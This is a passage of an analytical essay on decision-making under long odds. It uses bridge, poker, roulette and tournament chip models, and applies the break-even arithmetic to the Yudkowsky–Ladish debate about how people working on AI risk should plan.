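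An opponent who expects a contract to fail can double it, which raises the stakes. According to BridgeHands' *The Score*, the first missing trick then costs a vulnerable declarer 200 points and the second another 300. If the contract makes, the value of the tricks doubles to 240 and the declarer gets an extra 50. The three scores become 790, −200 and −500, so the gain is 990 and the cost is 300. The hopeful line now needs a chance of

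300/(990 + 300) ≈ 23.3%.

The same calculation works for other contracts. In each of these, the declarer is vulnerable and must choose between a line that always fails by one trick and a line that either makes the contract or fails by two. Two spades is a contract for eight tricks, and six spades is for 12. The declaring side can reply to a double by redoubling, which raises the stakes again.

| Contract | Made | One trick short | Two tricks short | Chance the hopeful line needs |
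|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six spades | 1,430 | −100 | −200 | 6.1% |
| Four spades | 620 | −100 | −200 | 12.2% |
| Four spades, doubled | 790 | −200 | −500 | 23.3% |
| Four spades, redoubled | 1,080 | −400 | −1,000 | 28.8% |
| Two spades | 110 | −100 | −200 | 32.3% |

A declarer with a 20% chance of making the contract should try for it in four spades but not in two spades, where the extra lost trick means the same 100-point loss but success gains much less. The same declarer shouldn't try if an opponent has doubled four spades, because the double raises the chance of success needed to justify the attempt. The double may also mean that the actual chance is lower, since opponents tend to double when they hold good cards.

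A declarer who considered only the winnable worlds would choose the hopeful line in every row of the table. This shortcut does little harm in six spades, where a chance of one in 16 is enough to justify the hopeful line, but it is risky in two spades. These thresholds are for a declarer who wants the highest average score in points, but many tournaments convert the points into something else before ranking the players.

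### Pot odds

The conflict is starker in poker, where the term "out" comes from, because a poker player can fold. Suppose a player has four spades after four of the five shared cards have been dealt. Nine of the 46 unseen cards are outs, so the chance of a flush is 19.6%. Assume that the player will win with the flush and lose without it, and that nobody will bet again. The pot is $100, including the bet the opponent has just made.

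Folding is the safe plan. It gains and loses nothing from here, because the money the player already put into the pot is gone. If the player calls, which means matching the opponent's bet, a card that completes the flush wins $100 and any other card loses the price of the call.

If the call costs $20, the player needs a 20/120, or 16.7%, chance of winning to break even. The player has a 19.6% chance, so should call, for an average profit of about $3.50. If the call costs $50, the player needs a 50/150, or 33.3%, chance and should fold, because calling would lose about $20.70 on average. The right decision changes even though the outs are the same. The most this player should pay to see the last card is about $24.

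A player who took "playing to your outs" literally would call both bets. Only calling can win the pot, so it has the higher win probability at any price, even $1,000 to see the last card.

Poker players call the ratio of the pot to the price of a call the pot odds. Slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) work backwards from the chance of winning to the largest bet worth calling. The player again has nine outs, but with two cards to come and $380 in the pot before the opponent bets. The slides use a 34% chance of a flush, which gives a limit of $404. They calculate that chance from 49 unseen cards, but a player who has seen two private cards and three shared ones has only 47 left to see. With the correct count, the chance is 35% and the limit rises to about $442.

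It may seem odd that a player who will probably miss should risk more than the pot held to begin with. The reason is that the opponent's bet goes into the pot too. If the opponent bets x into a pot of P, the player pays x for a chance to win P + x, and the break-even chance is

x/(P + 2x).

However large the bet, a caller needs less than an even chance of winning to break even. Mike Caro, a professional player and teacher, makes this point in a note added in 2022 to Poker1's *For Jan Bowman*. He generally advises that "you should usually call and expect to lose", because the few wins pay for the many losses. This advice is based on the money already in the pot rather than on optimism, and a large enough bet into a small enough pot makes folding right for most weak hands.

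Real hands also have later bets, so Caro weighs the chance of winning against the total cost of staying in and the likely final size of the pot. The $50 call in the example becomes right if the player can expect to win an average of at least $106 more when the flush comes. But a fifth spade would put three spades face up on the table, and an opponent who sees them may not pay that much.

### How to play and how much to pay

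The probability of the winnable worlds doesn't affect which line to play, but it does affect how much the player should pay to keep playing. The earlier example with 40 cards left in the deck shows both. Line A wins with two of the cards and line B with six, and there is a chance q that the opponent holds a card that beats both lines. Now suppose winning is worth $100, and the player must either pay a fee to draw the last card or concede without paying.

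| q | Better line | Chance of winning with it | Most the player should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 15% | $15.00 |
| 0.5 | B | 7.5% | $7.50 |
| 0.9 | B | 1.5% | $1.50 |
| 0.99 | B | 0.15% | $0.15 |

The optimist who puts q at 0.1 and the pessimist who puts it at 0.99 still agree on line B, but they disagree about whether to pay a $5 fee. The optimist has a 13.5% chance of winning and should pay, while the pessimist should concede. If the pessimist has already paid, he can't get the money back, and line B is still the better line.

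The algebra is short. The most that a plan is worth paying for is

P(winnable) × P(plan wins | winnable) × value of winning.

Every plan has the same first and last terms, so they cancel when a player compares plans that cost the same. But to decide whether to pay the fee, the player has to know how large those terms are.

The break-even rule uses the chance that the plan works, which can be well below the chance that some plan would have worked. With q at zero, the world is winnable in 20% of cases, but line B wins in only 15%. A player who used the 20% figure by mistake would pay up to $20 for a draw worth $15.

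South seemed to be deciding only how to play the hand, but one line lost 100 points more than the other in the worlds where South could not win. That difference is harder to notice in bridge because nobody charges a fee for choosing a line. Whenever two plans lose by different amounts, choosing between them also means deciding how much to risk.

### A 2% improvement and a 0.02% one

People who worry about AI have had the same disagreement. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, recommends the Magic player's attitude to people who think humanity will probably not survive advanced AI. He describes limiting your losses as a tempting strategy that almost always fails when you are far enough behind. In poker, however, a player with a weak hand and a large bet to match should usually limit their losses by folding.

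A reader made this objection in the comments on *Don’t die with dignity* on the forum LessWrong. Suppose some drastic or expensive action would improve humanity's chance of surviving a powerful AI with hostile or indifferent goals. A 2% improvement might be worth a lot of pain, while a 0.02% improvement might not be. But someone whose only aim is to win if possible would take the action in both cases, provided it was the best out available.

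The cost here is due whether or not the action works, so by the break-even rule the action is worth taking only if the improvement in the chance of survival, multiplied by the value of survival, exceeds the cost. If the two figures are read as percentage points, an improvement of 2 points is worthwhile if survival is worth more than 50 times the cost, and an improvement of 0.02 points is worthwhile if survival is worth more than 5,000 times the cost.

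When everyone's life is at stake, even the second condition may not be hard to meet. A 0.02% chance of saving eight billion people is worth 1.6 million lives on average, which would justify a very expensive research programme if it required only money. The objection is therefore strongest against actions whose downsides are also enormous. Actions that harm other people have a further problem, because they may reduce the chance of survival in the worlds that the plan ignores.

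Ladish had already partly addressed drastic plans, writing that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work and that playing to your outs doesn't justify carrying out bad ones. The commenter replied that when every plan has a very low chance of working, what matters instead is whether the plans with the highest chance are crazy or violent. I think the reply is right about the logic. Ladish's answer excludes plans that don't improve the odds, but a plan can improve them slightly and still do far too much harm. Only a rule that takes the harm into account can exclude that plan.

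The commenter was wrong on one detail, the suggestion that playing to your outs makes sense in games where the worst win is better than the best result short of a win. In four spades, making the contract is always better than failing, but a declarer with only a 10% chance of making it should take the safe line, which scores −100, because the hopeful line would average 0.1 × 620 − 0.9 × 200 = −118. Playing to your outs is safe when failing is no worse under one plan than under another, or when a win is so valuable that no difference between losses could matter.

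Defenders of playing to your outs can accept all of this arithmetic and reply that C is often zero. It is zero when all losses are equal and trying gives up nothing. Then C/(G + C) is also zero, so any chance above zero is enough. Jones was in this situation against Ruel, if he was right about how many draws he had left.

The answer is a good one for a single game of Magic, but even in Magic, trying to save a game can hurt a player's chances of winning the match. Tournament rounds have a time limit, so a player who spends 20 minutes on a nearly hopeless first game may not have time to win the next two. That player should concede the first game if saving the time for the other two gives a better chance of winning the match.

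## The case against acting on an improbable assumption

When Craig Jones aimed his Char at Ruel, he planned for a burn spell he probably wouldn't draw. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe shouldn't plan this way. He helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very powerful AI safe. His *MIRI announces new “Death With Dignity” strategy* appeared on 1 April 2022, and Ladish replied with *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*.

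Although the title was an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky seriously thought humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI. Nobody knew how to solve alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend, and he saw nobody on course to solve it.

Much of his post is a dialogue with an imagined questioner who has a clever scheme for saving the world. There are strong arguments that the scheme can't work, but if they are right, everyone will die anyway. So the questioner proposes to act as if the scheme will work, because all the value lies in the worlds where it does.

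The card player's proof has the same form, but Yudkowsky still tells the questioner no.

### Yudkowsky's reasons

His first objection is about honesty. Someone who plans around a false belief is planning for a world that is easier to save than the real one, and he would rather keep seeing the situation as it is, even if it is hopeless. He also answers the questioner in terms of expected utility.

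If humanity survives, Yudkowsky expects it to be because some part of the problem turned out easier than he believed. He calls such a good surprise a miracle. The people who can use it will be those who kept an accurate picture of their situation and kept improving their poor chances, because they will have the resources and judgement to act. Someone who has bet everything on one particular miracle will probably be badly placed to use a different one.

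He doesn't think good surprises are common. When engineers are wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually explodes even sooner than they feared rather than reaching its target on half the fuel.

Yudkowsky thinks people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they get bad news, they reason that if it is true they are doomed, so they may as well assume it is false. After several such assumptions, they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. If there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, he writes, a person could use it exactly once, and people who think this way usually don't keep track of how many times they have used it.

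Such schemes may also be less likely to work than they seem. Nobody has built an AI more capable than people in every respect, and nobody could fully test one before having to rely on it. In such a field, he says, a scheme that looks certain to succeed, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has no chance at all.

Desperate schemes tend to do harm, because their inventors have learned to dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. The schemes also use up resources that could have gone to preparing for a good surprise.

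The questioner also raises the idea of lying to the public about how much hope there is, to keep people calm and raise money. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lie, they can no longer rely on each other's word, which they would need to do if a real chance appeared. He adds that even someone who would break their principles to save the world shouldn't break them for a plan that won't save it. The break-even rule supports this last point, because the less likely a plan is to work, the less harm it can justify.

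### Which reasons affect the proof

The proof requires that all plans do equally well in the worlds a player sets aside. Yudkowsky rejects this requirement in his argument about survivors. The questioner treats every world where the scheme fails as lost, but some of those worlds may contain a different good surprise. A person who had committed everything to the scheme could not use that surprise to win, as someone who stayed flexible could.

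His argument about harm also contradicts it, because a scheme that wastes money or trust lowers the chance of survival in the worlds where the scheme fails. A scheme that also changes what other people do can violate the proof's other premise, that the choice of plan doesn't affect how probable each world is.

The claim that schemes rarely work concerns the plan's chance of winning in the worlds that remain, which the proof takes as given, and not either of the proof's premises. There is good reason to expect people to overestimate that chance. Suppose someone thinks of 100 schemes, only one of which would work, and checks them with a test that passes 90% of good schemes and 10% of bad ones. On average, 0.9 good schemes and 9.9 bad ones pass, so a scheme that passes works only about 8% of the time. Yudkowsky gives no data for cutting 40% to zero, though, and his figure is better read as advice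 to discount heavily.

The rest of the case is psychological. Someone can use the proof without piling up assumptions or believing any of them, as Jones did. But he had to keep his plan separate from his beliefs for only one turn of a card game. It may be much harder to do so for years when a career depends on the assumption.

The researcher Scott Garrabrant extends the argument about survivors. He argues that if you think everything is doomed, your best out is that your view of the world is wrong.

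A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a pessimist is 90% confident in a gloomy theory on which humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and gives the other 10% to a more hopeful theory on which the chance is 30%. The total chance of survival is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.09%.

The hopeful theory accounts for 3 of those 3.09 percentage points, or 97%. This pessimist should therefore plan mainly for the world where that theory is true, despite thinking it probably false. A desperate measure that helps only if the gloomy theory is true is aimed at the other 3%.

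Robson's declarer reasoned the same way, needing East to hold the ace and inferring that West must then have the queen. The pessimist needs humanity to have a real chance, and if it does, the pessimist's theory is probably wrong. Garrabrant concludes that in such a world we would not want mistaken people to take big risks on everyone's behalf.

### How many assumptions are too many?

Five independent assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true leave very little probability:

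0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032%.

The proof implies that a player who can win only if five unlikely things happen should plan for all five, because doing so loses nothing. Players do sometimes have to rely on more than one unlikely event. In a footnote to *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), the Magic player Justis Mills describes relying on a 10% event followed by an independent 30% one. That line of play wins 3% of the time, and it is correct if every other line wins less often.

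The number of assumptions also means little in itself. "East has the ace and West has the queen" could be one assumption or two. Five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, can be combined into a single assumption with a 0.032% chance, and a rule that allows exactly one assumption would allow it.

The case against acting on an improbable assumption depends on how much chance of winning the player gives up by doing so. Suppose a scheme always wins if all its assumptions are true, and never wins otherwise. The alternative is a flexible plan that has a 1% chance of winning if at least one of those assumptions is false, and no chance if they are all true.

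| Assumptions, each 20% likely | Scheme wins | Flexible plan wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.80% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.96% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.99% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 1.00% |

With these numbers, a plan that relies on two assumptions is more likely to win than the flexible plan, but a plan that relies on three is less likely to. With five assumptions, the flexible plan is 31 times as likely to win. If the flexible plan's chance in those worlds were 30%, even one assumption would be too many, and if it were 0.01%, five would be acceptable.

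So there is no general reason to stop at one improbable assumption. Yudkowsky's limit makes more sense as a rule for people who don't keep track of their assumptions, because someone allowed only one has to notice when they make it. In the table, the third assumption would feel no different from the second. It is just as likely to be true, and the scheme still works perfectly if it is.

### Ladish's reply

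Ladish accepts, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right response is to improve its odds as much as possible. He objects to the slogan. When he searched the web for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives, which made him think of people who have stopped fighting.

The alternative came from Ladish's conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix, in which Rose described playing to your outs in Magic. A good player who is far behind knows that most of the ways the game could go end in defeat, but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over. Ladish thinks only the mindset is different: "I think the strategy is identical," he writes.

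He thinks the mindset matters because discouraged people stop looking for good plans. In the comments, he mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. But he is not very confident that his own slogan would work better for most people.

In the questions and answers at the end of the post, Ladish takes up Yudkowsky's warning about "comfortable improbabilities". He admits that his slogan could encourage people to rely on them, but he distinguishes them from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to choose one to work on, even if the others probably won't come together in time.

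This distinction can be made exact. An assumption E is necessary if no available plan wins when E is false:

P(a wins | not E) = 0 for every plan a.

If winning requires E, ignoring the worlds where E is false excludes only worlds where the player would lose anyway. The player can do this with any number of necessary assumptions, however unlikely. An assumption is merely comfortable if it would make a favourite plan work but another plan could win without it.

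Robson's declarer had to assume that West did not have the ace, because no line of play could make the contract if West had it. Also assuming that East would make a mistake would have been comfortable but unnecessary, because the contract could succeed without that mistake.

A bridge player can count tricks to check whether an assumption is necessary, but with AI, people have to rely on judgment, which can be wrong. If someone makes five assumptions and each has an independent 90% chance of being necessary, the chance that all five are necessary is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Joe Collman warns in the comments that people don't know all their outs, which is a reason to put the chance for each assumption below 90%.

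Ladish's advice is more cautious than his slogan. He says a person with no outs should start looking for some, rather than take the closest thing to an out and try to make it work. This could mean searching for new alignment strategies, or for government measures that would allow more time.

Another commenter on Ladish's post thinks this makes the card-game comparison misleading. A Magic player can choose a play because it wins if they draw Fireball, a burn spell. The AI plans this commenter considers most promising are more like tidying up a program without knowing where the bugs are. They make many possible problems easier to deal with, but aren't aimed at any one of them.

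Both men recommend that kind of work, so Ladish is largely right that the strategy is the same. Yudkowsky is also playing to his outs, since he wants people to be ready for a miracle that he doesn't expect. But he prepares for a broad class of good surprises, while his questioner picks one in advance.

### Measuring progress in bits

Yudkowsky and Ladish also agree on what to maximise, the log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, this is

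L = log₂(p/(1 − p)).

Yudkowsky defines dignity as progress in humanity's log odds of survival, where doubling the odds adds one bit. He jokes that a project can earn one bit by doubling the chance of survival from 0% to 0%, which with less rounding might be an increase from 0.01% to 0.02%.

The purpose of "Death with Dignity" is partly motivational. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people often do nothing when even their best option has very little chance of success. They could try to change their psychology, which is difficult. They could persuade themselves that their chances are good, but that false belief would affect others and lead to bad predictions. Or they could change their goal from surviving to improving the odds, which they can achieve. On this reading, Yudkowsky prefers changing the goal because it is less likely to lead to bad decisions than adopting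 a false belief.

Bits also make it easier for people to agree on how much a project has achieved. If someone is opening a combination lock without knowing how many dials it has, learning one digit is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, however many dials are left. Similarly, if a breakthrough in alignment cuts an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%, the optimist sees ten times as much progress in percentage points. In bits, the two figures are close, at about 1.2 for the optimist and 1.0 for the pessimist.

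The measure works best when survival needs many improvements and each one multiplies the odds. If the chance starts at 0.01% and ten projects each double the odds, the first raises the chance by only 0.01 percentage points and the tenth by 4.4, for a final chance of about 9.3%. But the order of the projects doesn't affect the result, and leaving out any one of them would halve the final odds. Giving each project one bit is therefore fairer than giving nearly half the credit to whichever came last.

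A bit is not worth the same amount everywhere, however.

| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Yudkowsky writes that he worked hardest when survival seemed to have about a 50% chance, because effort mattered most then, and that he now tries a little less hard. If he had valued every doubling of the odds of survival equally, the lower odds would have given him no reason to slow down.

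### Averaging bits can pick the wrong project

The problem arises when a person is unsure how bad the situation is. Suppose there are two equally likely models, a hopeful one in which the chance of survival is 50% and a gloomy one in which it is 0.001%. There is enough money for only one of two projects. One multiplies the odds by ten only if the gloomy model is true, while the other doubles them only if the hopeful model is true.

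If a gloomy model and a hopeful model are equally likely, a project that multiplies the odds of survival by ten under the gloomy model adds 3.32 bits there, or 1.66 bits on average. A project that doubles the odds under the hopeful model adds 1 bit there, or 0.5 bits on average. But the first project only raises the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.01% under the gloomy model, while the second raises it from 50% to 66.7% under the hopeful one.

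| Project | Average gain in bits across the two models | Gain in overall probability | Gain in log odds of the overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the odds by ten in the gloomy model | 1.66 | 0.0045 points | 0.0003 bits |
| Double the odds in the hopeful model | 0.50 | 8.3 points | 0.58 bits |

Anyone who averages bits across the models will choose the first project, which does almost nothing for survival. The averaging causes this error. Log odds always rise with probability, so calculating the overall probability of survival first and then converting it to log odds will rank the projects correctly.

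One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that his measure breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the consistency requirements behind expected utility theory, and gave an example. Suppose a coin toss will give humanity either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, and the alternative is a certain 0.5% chance. The coin toss is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But if you average the log odds of its two results, it scores the same as a 0.32% chance, so it ranks below the certain 0.5%.

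The measure can even discourage people from finding things out. Before the toss, the overall chance of survival is 0.55%, which scores about −7.5 bits. Afterwards the chance will be either 0.1% or 1%, and the average score for those two results is about −8.3 bits. Learning the result therefore seems to make things worse by 0.8 bits, although it doesn't make anyone less likely to survive.

The best reply in the discussion compares the measure to a gambler's bankroll. If you stake all your money on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it, your average wealth rises by 2%. But if you do this ten times in a row, you have only about a 0.1% chance of avoiding bankruptcy. A gambler who expects many more bets should therefore stake a small fraction each time. Similarly, people who expect many more chances to improve humanity's odds should collect bits for now and avoid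 risking everything on a single attempt. Their long-run aim is still the highest probability of survival.

That is a reasonable defence of bits as a short-term guide, but it depends on having many opportunities left. Garrabrant points out that people who think the world is about to end may have only a few rounds of betting left, which weakens the usual case for small stakes. He still sees reasons for small stakes in a single round, including that people have more practice at being cautious than at gambling everything.

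Under standard expected utility theory, a given change in the risk of a bad outcome has the same value whatever the original risk was. *Gambling with Death* (Stefánsson, 2017) uses a life-and-death gamble to argue that this requirement is too strict. If so, a person could rationally care more about raising the chance of survival from 0% to 1% than from 50% to 51%.

This could affect how much they should spend on each improvement. But when two plans cost the same, they should still choose the one with the higher overall chance of survival, as the cautious player in Buchak's theory would. The argument therefore can't justify choosing the project for the gloomy model.

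People may not need a special unit to stay motivated, either. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, which credits the idea to Ryan Greenblatt, argues that trying hard still has enormous expected value when doom is likely, because there is so much to save. Multiplying a small probability by a very large number is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and it avoids the problem with averages, but it probably motivates some people and not others.

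### The phrase since 2022

People who write about AI risk still use both slogans and disagree about their effects. *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* finds Ladish's approach mostly fine but raises some tentative worries. One is that the approach leads more easily to fantasy plans. Another is that it pushes people to look for a complete route to success, when many useful steps are only parts of one, such as better understanding how AI systems work internally or talking to governments.

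Ladish's point about necessary parts partly answers that second worry, since a person can work on one part without having planned the rest. Another question raised in the collection is whether people can stay motivated by a goal they think they will almost certainly miss. They might stay motivated by aiming to play to their outs as well as possible, but that would be much the same as aiming for dignity.

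Its companion piece, *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, describes a middle position called "creating space for miracles", which means doing work that probably won't help but would put people in a better position if something went unexpectedly well. The guide also warns against telling yourself that the world is doomed but your own plan will work. This is in effect Yudkowsky's advice, with room for perhaps a 3% or 5% chance of survival.

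An August 2026 *FAQ* on reprogenetics, the genetic engineering of future children, recommends using it to produce much more intelligent people, who might then solve alignment or find another way to avoid extinction. Using Ladish's phrase, the *FAQ* argues that we should play to our outs, that outs are scarce, and that increasing human intelligence is one of them.

The obvious objection is that the children would need 15 or 20 years to grow up. The *FAQ* concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities or better, arrives within 15 years. But it argues that those worlds offer few other outs unless alignment is easy.

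Whether it makes sense to plan for a long wait before AGI depends on how hard alignment is. If it is too hard for people of present-day intelligence, a long wait may be necessary, and planning for one discards little. If it is easier than that, some worlds where AGI arrives soon are winnable, and a long wait is only a comfortable assumption. The *FAQ* argues at length that alignment is extremely hard, but says that people should still try in worlds with short timelines. It gives its own estimates in percentage points, not bits.

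For instance, it imagines work that would make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and its arrival before then means extinction, the benefit is the chance that it arrives between those two dates:

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5.2%.

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the benefit is about 1 percentage point. The table adds a third case, with a 30% chance each year, and also gives the benefit in bits.

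| Chance of AGI each year | Survival if safe in 50 years | Survival if safe in 40 years | Gain, in percentage points | Gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 12.9% | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.000002% | 0.00006% | 0.00006 | 5.1 |

The sooner someone expects AGI, the less this work improves the chance of survival, but the higher its score in bits. Someone who is unsure which row is right and averages the last column would therefore give the project the most credit for the one case where it is almost worthless.

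## What changes when outcomes come in degrees

A player who needs a win and a player who wants the best average result can face the same position, agree on every probability and still be right to play differently. Roulette is the simplest example because the only decision is how much to bet.

### Bold play

Leonard Savage, who proposed the sure-thing principle, also wrote *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) with Lester Dubins, a book about gamblers who have to reach a goal. Suppose a gambler has 100 units, needs 200, and can only bet on red at an American roulette wheel. Red comes up 18 times in 38, and a winning bet gains the amount staked. The gambler plays until the money has doubled or run out.

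Staking all 100 units on one spin works 18/38, or 47.4%, of the time. Staking one unit at a time works with probability

1/(1 + (20/18)^100) ≈ 1/37,650.

Any sequence of one-unit bets that ends at 200 has 100 more wins than losses. Swapping every win for a loss and every loss for a win gives a sequence that ends at 0. A loss is 20/18 times as likely as a win, so the swapped sequence is (20/18)^100, or about 37,649, times as likely. Every sequence that ends at 200 pairs with one that ends at 0 in this way, so ruin is more likely than success by the same factor.

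The casino's edge also explains the result. A gambler loses an average of 1/19 of each unit staked, so staking more in total increases the expected loss. The gambler must finish with 0 or 200, so the chance of success is the average final fortune divided by 200.

| Stake on each spin | Average total staked | Average final fortune | Chance of reaching 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 94.7 | 47.4% |
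| 50 | 199 | 89.5 | 44.8% |
| 10 | 918 | 51.7 | 25.9% |
| 1 | 1,900 | 0.005 | 0.003% |

Dubins and Savage called the best strategy bold play. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* describes it as staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. A gambler who has 150 units and wants 200 should therefore stake 50 and, if that loses, stake the remaining 100. This succeeds about 72.3% of the time.

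The result holds when each bet has the same chance of winning and that chance is below one half. It can fail if the chance depends on the gambler's fortune or if the casino limits the stakes. For instance, with a limit of 60 units and a goal of 200, bold play is no longer best when that chance is low enough.

Now suppose the gambler has no goal and values every unit equally. Not betting keeps 100 units, while the single bold bet leaves 94.7 on average. The gambler should not bet, even though that leaves no chance of reaching 200.

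Most people are somewhere between these two gamblers. The bold bet wins 47.4% of the time, so it is right if keeping 100 units is worth less than 47.4% as much as having 200. If keeping 100 is worth a third as much, the bet is right, and if it is worth half as much, the bet is wrong.

### Chips and prize money

Poker tournaments put players in this middle position. A player who runs out of chips is eliminated, and the prizes depend on the order of elimination. Chips have no cash value of their own, so a player deciding whether to risk them has to estimate their worth in prize money.

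The standard method is the Independent Chip Model (ICM). *Near-Exact Computation of Independent Chip Model Placement Probabilities for Thousands of Players* (2026) describes it as repeatedly drawing the next finisher, with each remaining player's chance proportional to their stack. So a player with 20% of the chips has a 20% chance of coming first. To find the chance of second place, the model removes the winner's chips and repeats the draw among the other players.

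Suppose three players have 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 chips, and the pot is empty. The player with 2,000 can fold or bet everything against the player with 3,000.

If the winner takes the whole prize, a player who folds has a 20% chance of winning it. Winning the all-in bet gives the player 4,000 chips and raises that chance to 40%, while losing reduces it to zero. The bet is right if it wins more than half the time.

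Now suppose the prizes are 50, 30 and 20. If the short stack folds, its chance of coming second has two parts, one for each player who could come first:

0.5 × 2,000/5,000 + 0.3 × 2,000/7,000 ≈ 28.6%.

The divisors are the chips left after removing the winner's stack. The short stack comes third in the remaining 51.4% of cases, so folding is worth

0.2 × 50 + 0.286 × 30 + 0.514 × 20 ≈ 28.86.

If it wins the all-in bet, the stacks become 5,000, 1,000 and 4,000. The same steps give the second row of the table.

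| Result | First | Second | Third | Average prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 20% | 28.6% | 51.4% | 28.86 |
| Bet everything and win | 40% | 44.4% | 15.6% | 36.44 |
| Bet everything and lose | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.00 |

Winning gains 7.59 and losing costs 8.86, so by the break-even rule the bet needs a chance of

8.86/(7.59 + 8.86) ≈ 53.9%.

A player with a 52% chance of winning a bet should make it if first place gets the whole prize, but fold if the prizes are 50, 30 and 20. If the top two players each got 50 and the third got nothing, the player would need a 57.5% chance to justify betting.

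Doubling a stack doubles the chance of first place but not the average prize. Some of the missing value goes to the player who stays out of the hand. If the all-in bet has a 50% chance, the short stack loses 0.63 on average and its opponent loses 0.42. The player with 5,000 chips stays out and gains 1.05, because someone else may go out first. Gilbert (2009), in *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion*, found that under the ICM any fair bet between two players lowers the value of both their positions and raises everyone else's.

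### How far to trust the model

The ICM sets each player's chance of finishing first equal to their share of the chips, which is correct if players keep exchanging chips in fair bets until one player has them all. The chances of finishing second or third are less certain because, as Gilbert notes, they depend heavily on how one models the play, including the size of the pots.

Diaconis and Ethier (2020), in *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM*, compare the ICM with a game in which two randomly chosen players toss a fair coin for one chip. They apply this game to the last three players in the main event of the 2019 World Series of Poker. Hossein Ensan, who went on to win, had about 63% of the chips. The coin-tossing game gives him a 5.1% chance of going out first, while the ICM gives him 7.5%.

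The gap becomes very large when the stacks are very unequal. Suppose two players have one chip each and a third has the rest. Under the ICM, the third player's chance of going out first is about 2/N², where N is the total number of chips. In the coin-tossing game, that chance shrinks in proportion to 1/N³. If N is a thousand times larger, the chance falls by a factor of a million under the ICM and a billion in the coin-tossing game.

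Real tournaments aren't fair coin tosses either, since players differ in skill and choose how much to bet. Kim (2025), in *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model*, tested the ICM on 2,500 tournament snapshots covering 33,478 players. The model predicted winnings better than assuming that players finish in order of their chip counts, with a mean squared error of 0.0043 against 0.0068.

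Kim also looked at 1,504 snapshots with ten or fewer players left. Players with stacks in the largest quarter won more than the ICM predicted, by an average of 0.56% of the remaining prize money, while those in the smallest quarter won less, by an average of 0.44%. An earlier study of 25 events had found the ICM about right for short stacks, but it covered only 294 players, so Kim's figure is more reliable.

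In the example, the ICM probably overstates the value of folding for the short stack. Subtracting 0.44 from that value, and leaving the others unchanged, lowers the required chance of winning from 53.9% to about 51.2%. This correction is rough because Kim's average mixes many tournaments and stack sizes. The required chance is still above 50%, but perhaps by much less than in the ICM calculation.

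### The same bridge hand under two scoring systems

In bridge, the same cards can be played under different scoring systems. *Proper Play Depends on Scoring* (Pavlicek, 1985) gives a hand where South is the declarer in three no-trumps, a contract to take nine tricks without a trump suit. West leads a low spade. Dummy has the ace, jack and two of spades, South has the queen, nine and four, and one of the defenders has the king.

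Declarer can play dummy's ace at once and then lead hearts, which will provide four tricks once the opponents have played their ace. Three diamonds, the ace of clubs and the ace of spades bring the total to nine. The opponents cannot win enough club tricks first.

The other choice is to play a low spade from dummy. If West has the king, South wins the trick and can take three spade tricks in all, for a total of eleven. But if East has the king, East wins and leads a club. The opponents then set up their clubs before South has set up the hearts, and the contract fails by one trick, as it did at the table.

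In rubber bridge, where the points themselves count, Pavlicek recommends the ace. The scores used in tournaments show roughly how much the extra tricks are worth. A vulnerable declarer scores 600 for making three no-trumps, plus 30 for each extra trick, and loses 100 for failing by one. The low spade therefore risks 700 points to gain 60, so it needs a chance of

700/(700 + 60) ≈ 92.1%.

West usually leads from a long suit. The opponents have seven spades between them, so West has the king about 57% of the time if West has four spades, and about 71% if West has five. Both figures assume that West would lead a spade with or without the king, and both are far below 92%.

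Pavlicek recommends the low spade in matchpoint tournaments, where many pairs play the same hand and each pair earns a point for every other pair it outscores and half a point for a tie. The size of the difference no longer matters, since a pair earns nothing for losing to another pair, whether by 30 points or 700.

The chance needed falls to 50%. If all the other declarers play the ace, a low spade beats them when West has the king and loses to them when East has it, and the ace ties. If they all play low, the ace beats them only when East has the king. In both cases, the low spade is better when West is more likely to have the king. Bernard Magee Bridge's *Matchpoint Tactics* (2026) is slightly more cautious about contracts that most pairs will reach, and recommends risking the contract for an extra trick if the chance is "well over 50%".

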